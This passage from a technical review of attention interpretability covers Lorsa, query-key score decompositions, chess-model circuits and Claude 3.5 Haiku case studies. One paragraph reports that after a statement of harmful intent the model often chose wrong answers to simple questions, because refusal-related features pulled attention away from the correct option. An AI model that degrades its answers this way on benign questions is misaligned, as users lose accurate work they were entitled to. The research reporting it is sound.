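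With 24 tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about one significant difference, so some of the nine are probably real. But a 6 to 3 split between the methods could easily arise by chance, and He and colleagues reasonably call the result parity. If routing were an essential part of the unit, one might expect units that include it to be clearly easier to describe. By this measure they aren't, but the measure may be too blunt to tell. Scores for both methods fell in deeper layers, and one explanation the researchers offer is that the labelling model handles long-range dependencies poorly, which are what Lorsa should be good at capturing.

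They also measured how many original heads each Lorsa head draws on. To do this, they divided the Lorsa head's output among the original heads and counted how many it takes to reach 90% of the total.

| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa heads |
|---|---|
| 1 | about a half |
| 2 | about a quarter |
| 3 | about an eighth |
| more than 3 | about an eighth |

He and colleagues say in their main text that about 25% of units are spread across multiple heads, but in their appendix they give a figure of roughly half. The lower figure matches the share of units that need three or more heads. The count depends heavily on the 90% threshold, since a unit that gets 85% of its output from one head counts as shared. On either figure, a large minority of units don't fit inside one head, which agrees with the MTC results. The "you" head, for example, is split almost equally between two original heads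 that both perform induction. This could be one unit in superposition or two heads doing the same work.

Lorsa generally reconstructs the attention output less accurately than an SAE does. This is expected, because an SAE receives the vector it has to reproduce, while Lorsa has to compute that vector from the residual stream. The two methods' errors tend to be large in the same layers and on the same tokens, and they point in similar directions.

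If SAEs failed mainly because they ignore routing, a method that learns routing should make different errors. The two methods' errors overlap, which suggests that much of what an SAE misses has some other cause. He et al. mention very rare features as a possible cause, as well as structure that no small set of directions can capture. Some of the overlap might arise only because tokens with large attention outputs tend to have large errors under any method, but this wouldn't explain why the errors share a direction.

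Both methods also have many dead units. Most of the Lorsa heads and most of the latents in the comparison SAEs were inactive. Wang and colleagues reduced the number of dead latents in attention SAEs by choosing better starting directions, and they adapted the idea to Lorsa by starting each group of Lorsa heads in the directions that one original head uses.

### A chess model and a second language model

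Claims about routing are hard to check in ordinary text because nobody knows for certain which earlier word should matter. They are easier to check in chess, where the rules determine which squares a piece can reach. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied Lorsa to a version of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program whose network treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token. They replaced the attention layers with Lorsa and the MLPs with transcoders, and believe they were the first to break down a full transformer in this way.

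Many of their Lorsa units stand for relations between squares. Two of them, in layers 7 and 8, fire on squares the player's bishop can reach and draw their activation from the bishop's square. The researchers wrote a rule for each unit and compared it with the board. When the layer 8 unit fired, the rule held 98.7% of the time, and the unit fired on 85.8% of the squares that fitted the rule. For the layer 7 unit, the figures were 86.3% and 65.8%. These units are good examples of features that attention creates, because a label such as "reachable by the bishop" only makes sense for the two squares together.

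In one position, White can checkmate by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen, because a bishop on d3 guards that square. The network gave this move a probability of 28.75%. Three Lorsa units, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carried information about the bishop from d3 to h7. When Lin and colleagues removed the link between the two squares from all three, the probability fell to 23.35%. In another test, they took a unit that marks squares guarded by the opponent's rook and copied its activation to h7, which the rook does not guard. The probability of the queen move dropped to 9.32%, as expected if the network now treated the pawn as defended.

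The researchers also subtracted twice the normal contribution of the three units, and the probability fell to 0.7%. This result is harder to interpret than that of simple removal, because subtracting double the contribution reverses its sign instead of just removing it.

Three chess players rated how consistent the units were from 1 to 5, without knowing each unit's type. Lorsa units averaged 3.73, transcoder units 4.15 and ordinary MLP neurons 2.05. The players didn't see which squares the Lorsa units read from, which probably made these units harder to understand. The comparison included no attention-output SAEs, so the ratings don't show whether learning the routing helped. The replacement is far from exact. Explained variance was above 60% in every layer, but for Lorsa it dipped in the middle of the network.

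The Fudan group behind Lorsa has since returned to language models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers attribution graphs for Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B in which Lorsa heads appear as nodes next to transcoder units. The group calls the combination a complete replacement model. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page dates the release, Llama Scope 2, to April 2026. Lorsa nodes let a graph show attention steps that earlier graphs folded into the links between MLP units. Case studies on the new graphs are needed to determine whether these steps are more informative than the attention-output latents that disappointed Anthropic's team.

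### Whose routing does a replacement layer learn?

Lorsa is trained to match the original layer's output but not its attention patterns, so it could produce the right output while attending to the wrong tokens. Suppose a text contains two words for pets, and each would contribute 5 to a unit if it received all of the attention. An original head with weights of 0.6 and 0.2 on them contributes 4, and so does a Lorsa head with weights of 0.2 and 0.6. Someone who looked at the Lorsa head would then name the wrong word as the main source.

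He et al. trained Lorsa with three treatments of the query and key weights. It left 12.4% of the variance unexplained when these weights were held fixed at the original model's values, 11.2% when they started at those values and could change during training, and 11.3% when they started at random values. They conclude that training finds information in the queries and keys that the original weights don't contain, and they present this as an advantage over methods that decompose only the OV circuit.

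The same result can also be read as a reason for caution. The original layer computes its output using only the original attention patterns, so any improvement from new patterns comes from making a sparse description easier, not from finding routing that the layer performs. New patterns might still be informative if a head serves several units at once, because its pattern is then a blend, and a separate pattern for each unit could describe the parts accurately. But a pattern that matched none of these parts would also lower the error if it made the sparse description easier.

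Lorsa explains 87.6% of the variance with the original routing held fixed, compared with 88.8% at best. This small gap is reassuring, because a researcher worried that Lorsa learns routing the original model doesn't use could choose the fixed version and lose little accuracy. The near tie between random and original initialization is less reassuring, because two layers can reach the same error with different attention patterns.

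Lorsa's agreement with known heads is also evidence in its favour. Its "you" head draws on the original model's heads 5.0 and 5.7, and a separate patching experiment on that model ranks both among its main induction heads. This supports Lorsa's routing for heads with well-understood functions. It provides little evidence about the thousands of Lorsa heads that have no known counterpart, where an invented pattern would be hardest to notice.

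Lin and colleagues lowered the risk by starting their chess Lorsa from the original query and key weights, though training could still change them. Their bishop experiment doesn't settle the issue, because they removed the link from d3 to h7 inside Lorsa, where a unit's activation has to fall when one of its largest terms disappears. The queen move also became less probable, which confirms that the rest of the network uses the units' output, but the original heads might have gathered the same information from another square.

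MTCs avoid most of this problem by building every pattern out of the original ones, but they leave those original patterns unexplained. A mix can still be misleading, since large positive and negative loadings could cancel in ways that match no real step in the model. DFA on an attention-output SAE is safer because it uses the model's actual patterns and value vectors, and learns nothing about routing that could be wrong.

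Researchers could test Lorsa directly on the original layer. They would stop the original heads from reading one source position and measure how much the layer's output changes along the direction that a Lorsa head writes. If the Lorsa head has the right routing, hiding the same position from it should change its activation by about the same amount. In the chess example, hiding d3 from the original heads at h7 should weaken the bishop signal there. A large mismatch would mean that the Lorsa head describes what the layer writes but not where the layer gets it.

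## Explaining why a head attended to the source token

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, answers "B" to the question "In what year did World War II end?" with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. DFA could trace a latent for "the answer is B" back to the option's letter, but it wouldn't explain why the heads read from that option. The answer depends on this choice, because the heads could have copied "A" or "C" in the same way. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found this gap in an earlier attribution graph for the prompt, which held the attention patterns fixed and linked "B" at the option directly to the prediction "B".

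### The attention score as a sum over pairs of latents

Before the softmax, a head gives each source position $s$ a score, which is the dot product of the destination's query with the source's key:

$$S(t,s) = (W_Q x_t) \cdot (W_K x_s).$$

(Models also divide by a constant, left out here.) The score is bilinear. If the source stays fixed, it is linear in the residual stream at the destination, and if the destination stays fixed, it is linear in the residual stream at the source. An SAE trained on the residual stream writes each of the two vectors as a sum of latents, a constant and a reconstruction error. Multiplying the two sums gives

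$$S(t,s) = \sum_{q,k} f_q f_k\, (W_Q d_q)\cdot(W_K d_k) \;+\; \text{terms with a constant or an error},$$

where $q$ runs over the latents at the destination and $k$ over those at the source, with activations $f$ and decoder directions $d$. The terms add up exactly to the score. The table of latent pairs for name mover head 9.9 in GPT-2 Small was a breakdown of this kind.

With invented numbers, the score that a head at the end of the prompt gives to option B might break down like this.

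| At the destination | At option B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| about to answer a multiple-choice question | correct answer | 3.0 |
| the constant | correct answer | 0.6 |
| open bracket | a number | 0.1 |
| any term with an error | | 0.3 |
| **Total** | | **4.0** |

A pair contributes only when both of its latents are active, so the 3.0 can't be divided between the query and the key. Turning off "correct answer" removes 3.6 and turning off "about to answer" removes 3.0, but turning off both removes only 3.6. Because of the constant's term, the head slightly favours correct answers even when there is no multiple-choice question to answer.

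If 100 latents are active at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, so researchers usually examine only the largest ones. The breakdown also treats the LayerNorm scales as constants, as recursive DFA does. Many models, including Pythia, encode position by rotating the queries and keys, so the strength of a pair also depends on the distance between the two tokens.

### How other positions change the effect of a pair

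A score isn't an attention weight. The softmax divides by a sum over every position $u$ that the head can read from:

$$A(t,s) = \frac{e^{S(t,s)}}{\sum_u e^{S(t,u)}}.$$

Suppose a head can read from one position in each of the three options, each with a score of 0. A pair that adds 2 to option B's score raises its weight from 33% to 79%. If the head can also read from the start of the text, and that position has a score of 6, the same pair raises B's weight only from 0.2% to 1.8%. A pair that adds 2 to all three options' scores, such as one that matches "about to answer" with "this is an option", doesn't change how the head divides its attention among the options, even if it ranks high in the list for B.

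So the list for one position doesn't explain why the head preferred that position. The difference between two positions' scores is more informative, because latent pairs that contribute equally to both cancel out, and the difference is still an exact sum of contributions from latent pairs. For more than two positions, *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) uses relative attention, which is the score at one position minus the average score at all the others. Relative attention is always positive when a position gets more than an equal share of the attention, but it can also be positive when the position gets less. With scores of 1, 3 and −3, the first position has a relative attention of 1 because the other two scores average to 0, but it gets only 12% of the attention because the second position's score is higher.

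Competition also lets a head follow a rule such as "read from A if it is present, otherwise from B" by giving A a higher score. Luger and colleagues say they cannot yet see such rules because they have studied one destination and one source at a time. Kamath and colleagues compute the pairs for every position, including those with negative contributions, but they have to look through them by hand to find the competitors that matter.

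### Learning matched pairs of queries and keys

One way to avoid a huge table of pairs is to learn units that already come in pairs. Jermyn and colleagues call their version QK diagonalization. One encoder turns a head's query vector into a set of query units, and another turns its key vectors into key units. Each query unit interacts only with its matching key unit. The method adds up the products of these pairs and applies a softmax. Training penalises the difference between the result and the head's real attention pattern, along with the number and strength of active units.

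The results were mixed. In the simplest version, where each unit reads a single direction, the researchers struggled to reproduce the attention patterns closely with far fewer active units than the head has dimensions. In almost every variation, about a thousand induction units accounted for nearly all of the reproduced attention pattern, and adding more units didn't help. When the researchers trained on one head at a time, the other units were mostly dead. When they trained on all of a layer's heads together, about half of the other units raised the attention scores and half lowered them, with almost no net effect.

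The induction units were often easy to interpret, and many matched something broader than an exact token. Some matched surnames, some matched syllables starting with C or K, and some matched words for spatial directions.

Jermyn and colleagues suspect that single directions can't describe attention patterns compactly, although they can't rule out a problem with training. This is plausible for induction, because a head that matches any repeated word needs a separate unit for each word if every unit has only one query direction and one key direction. An SAE on attention outputs likewise needs one latent for "board" and another for "dash". Jermyn and colleagues have since turned to units that read several directions at once, which could match a range of words but would be harder to describe.

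### Tracing interactions in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues instead kept the full table of pairs and looked for the few heads worth explaining. For each attribution graph link between a latent at the source and a latent at the destination, they calculated how much of the link each head carries, which they call its head loading. Like DFA, this calculation multiplies a head's attention weight by what its OV circuit would move. They then broke down the scores of the heads with the largest loadings.

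The researchers considered building these graphs from attention-output latents or multitoken transcoders. With both, reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until the errors dominated the graph, so the researchers chose SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. The drawback is that links through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt under study. For a single attention-output latent, the two kinds of SAE can be used together, with DFA identifying the head and source position and residual-stream latents then explaining the attention score.

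In the World War II question, the main heads matched "correct answer" latents at the options with both the constant and a latent for being about to give a multiple-choice answer at the end of the prompt. To test this, the researchers weakened the "correct answer" latents at option B and added them at A or C, changing only the input to the heads' keys. They report that the model's answers supported their account, but they couldn't work out how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because reconstruction errors hid the inputs from other tokens.

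A second test separates where a head attends from what it copies. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The heads that copy the name match latents for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" latents at "Sally" only from the keys of the important heads, so the heads could still have copied the name if they had attended to it. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

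They had to change between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. They think this is because later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. A test on a single head could therefore miss a real cause.

The list of pairs can also show that a head combines several matches. In a version of the text with "Aunt Mary Sue", the second "Mary" matched "the token after 'Mary'", as in ordinary induction, and "name of an aunt or uncle" matched itself. The two contributions added up, and neither depended much on the other.

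### When the source token is the same in both cases

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when the prompt says "red" instead. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the color of a banana and compare it with the stated color, but found no clear evidence of this. A latent for plausible properties was active in the yellow prompt, and one for discordant statements was active in the red prompt. Both latents received strong input from the "banana" token, largely through latents for nouns in general.

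One group of heads, which the researchers call concordance heads, attended to "banana" when the color fitted. Another group, the discordance heads, attended to it when the color didn't fit. In the concordance heads, the pair of "yellow" and "banana" raised the attention score, and the pair of "red" and "banana" lowered it. These effects were reversed in the discordance heads.

Attention-output latents for "this property fits" and "this property doesn't fit" would both have "banana" as their main source. DFA by head would separate them, but only the attention scores explain why one group of heads attended and the other didn't. Weakening a "yellow" latent and strengthening a "red" one in the queries of these heads moved attention from the concordance heads to the discordance heads and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, so they probably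 test a relation more general than color.

The attended token can also look irrelevant. Luger and colleagues found that, in a text about a trip to Zambia, a head in the same model attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The strongest pair of latents was one for Ivory Coast at "Ivory" and one for Zambia at "a". An earlier head had read the name of a Zambian charity and written the Zambia latent at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

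They think this head attends between a place and something that doesn't belong with it. In 98% of 185 sentences that each listed four cities from one country and one from elsewhere, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. This explains only part of the Ivory Coast example, though. When the other African countries replaced it, the median attention was 0.27, so most drew far less than Ivory Coast did, even though they didn't fit the text either.

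### How far "correct answer" explains multiple choice

The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* gives a reason to doubt that the model always finds the right option by looking for a "correct answer" mark. If the options come before the question, the model can't mark an option as correct while reading it, because it hasn't seen the question yet. The post reports three combinations of Llama 3 models and question sets with at least 90% accuracy whether the question came before or after the options. The heads with the largest direct effects on the answer were almost the same in both cases, and the top ones ranked the same.

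This shows that the models must have another way to choose when the options come first. It is weaker evidence that they use the same method when the question comes first, because one head can match several kinds of pair. Luger and colleagues' answer-selection head matched entirely different latents in multiple-choice questions, sentiment labels and dialogues. When the options come first, a head might match what the question asks for with the content of each option. The post's author accepts that the heads could serve both methods. Breaking down the heads' scores in both orders would help settle this.

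Other pairs can outweigh the "correct answer" pair. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates - November 2025* describes two-option questions that follow a statement of harmful intent. Claude 3.5 Haiku often chose the wrong option, although the "correct answer" latents were usually still stronger at the correct one. Pairs related to harm and refusal lowered the correct option's score until the two options received similar attention. The researchers compared pairs with 1,000 random pairs in the same head to judge whether they were unusually strong, a useful check that a sorted list doesn't provide. Weakening one refusal latent restored most of the correct answers, but weakening the harm latent it interacts with did not do so consistently. Reconstruction errors also interacted with the refusal latent in ways the researchers haven't worked out.

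### From one text to a general rule

Breaking down one score explains only one attention weight in one text. In the head that connects "1" with "776" in 1776, Luger and colleagues found latent pairs that matched the first digit with the three that follow, which suggested that the head would make this connection for every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tried each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, a cutoff that neither the attention patterns nor the latent pairs had shown.

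Friedman and colleagues meant their rules for GPT-2 Small to hold across texts. They distinguish absence rules, such as the one for "twitter"; skip-gram rules, such as "If … then"; and counting rules, which depend on how often something occurs or on which of two things occurs more often. They tested only the skip-gram rules as predictors of whether a latent fires. For each latent, they predicted firing if at least one rule matched. A rule matches if its current-token latent is active at the destination, its source latent is active at the destination or any earlier token, and both the attention score and the value score are positive.

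They ranked the candidate rules in two ways. The simpler ranking multiplies each pair's attention score by its value score. The second uses a small set of texts to measure how sensitive the latent's activation is to each pair's attention score. With fewer rules, the second ranking found more of the texts on which a latent fired, but it also wrongly predicted firing more often. Later layers needed more rules and their predictions were still worse, perhaps partly because of the residual-stream latents that make up the rules.

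The main weakness of these rules is that they leave out the softmax. A rule can predict firing from a positive attention score alone, but a score of 2 can mean a weight of less than 2% if another token scores much higher. Absence rules are an attempt to account for this competition, one competitor at a time. Friedman and colleagues also point out that several pairs can affect the same attention weight. The match between "if" and "then" may raise the attention score while their positions lower it, and a rule with one latent at each end can't represent both effects.

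### Singular vectors of the query and key weights

The methods so far need latents from an SAE, which may not match the directions a head uses. Franco and colleagues start from the head's weights alone. They multiply the query and key weights into one matrix and apply the singular value decomposition, which writes it as

$$W_Q^{\top} W_K = \sum_n \sigma_n\, u_n v_n^{\top},$$

where the $u_n$ are perpendicular to one another, as are the $v_n$, and each $\sigma_n$ gives the strength of a pair. The attention score becomes

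$$S(t,s) = \sum_n \sigma_n\,(u_n \cdot x_t)(v_n \cdot x_s).$$

Each query direction $u_n$ now interacts with only one key direction $v_n$. QK diagonalization is meant to learn this one-to-one pairing, but here the sum is exact and needs no training. A head in GPT-2 Small has at most 64 such pairs.

This mathematics doesn't guarantee that the directions mean anything. To find out when they do, Franco and colleagues trained a small network both to store features and to attend between tokens with particular pairs of features. When attention depended on one pair, its two features lined up with the head's strongest pair of singular vectors. When it depended on 20 pairs, with 100 features in 50 dimensions, all 20 lined up. They also proved that the alignment is exact for a single pair if the features are spread evenly in all directions. If they aren't, the singular vectors are tilted by a predictable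 amount. When the unevenness was close to the greatest found in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity was still above 0.75.

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the researchers tested a consequence of alignment, which is that if a head attends because of a few features, a few singular pairs should account for its relative attention. In Pythia-160M, they examined heads known to matter for indirect object identification and typically needed between one and four pairs. This number fell during training. Relative attention was no longer concentrated in a few pairs when they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, so the concentration doesn't come from a few large singular values. In GPT-2, the number of pairs was also small for most of the heads they examined.

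Their way of counting probably makes the breakdown look simpler than it is, because it finds the smallest set of terms whose sum reaches the total. If the terms are 6, 3, 2 and −5, the total is 6 and one term is enough, even though the −5 is nearly as large. The heads also come from a circuit for a single task, in which a few features may well decide where a head attends. This could explain why singular vectors look promising while Jermyn and colleagues struggled to find a few units that reproduced a head's patterns on general text.

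Singular vectors also come without labels. Franco and colleagues did not examine which features the vectors represent in real models, though they cite earlier studies that found many such vectors interpretable. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) starts from properties researchers already want to find, such as the semantic category of a word, and locates the parts of a head's query and key space that represent them. The score can then be divided into a share for each part and a remainder that is still unexplained.

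### What a latent's token profile leaves out

Weights can also show what a latent does after it fires. The usual check compares its decoder direction with the output vocabulary to see which tokens it promotes. Comparing its encoder direction with the token embeddings shows which input tokens it responds to. For latents on the residual stream, Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, also pass each decoder direction through the query and key weights of every head in the next layer, to see whether the latent changes what its position attends to or how much attention that position receives.

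For each head, they score every pair of latents and apply a softmax as if each latent were a separate token. A latent is a query specialist if, in at least one head, it gives more than 95% of its attention to ten key latents. A latent is a key hub if the ten queries that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their attention on average. Both kinds appear at every depth in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

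The calculation is artificial, because a real position contains many latents and a head compares positions rather than individual latents. Liu and Deng therefore removed specialists and hubs from real texts and measured the change in attention. For comparison, they removed another latent that was active at the same position and had a decoder of similar length. The specialist had the larger effect in 93% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, and the hub did in 88% to 98%. The median ratios of the two effects (43 to 2,161 for specialists) are less informative, because a ratio becomes very large when the comparison latent has almost no effect. Liu and Deng used the text that activated each latent most strongly, so the effects may be smaller on other text.

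In most layers of the Gemma models, latents without a clear group of associated tokens tended to interact more strongly with the next layer's queries and keys than latents with such a group. The interaction strengths of the two kinds of latent overlapped a lot, and the pattern could reverse in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B. But a latent that promotes no recognisable tokens may still have a clear role in determining where the next layer attends.

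The "and" latents in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, for example, help the model answer "Mary" in one text and another name in the next, so no fixed list of promoted tokens could include all the answers they support. They change which name a later head attends to. Liu and Deng's scores could also miss this effect, because they cover only the next layer and the information passes through head 8.6 before it enters the query of head 9.9. Finding the effect from the weights requires multiplying through head 8.6 as well, and confirming it requires removing a latent and checking whether head 9.9 attends to a different name.
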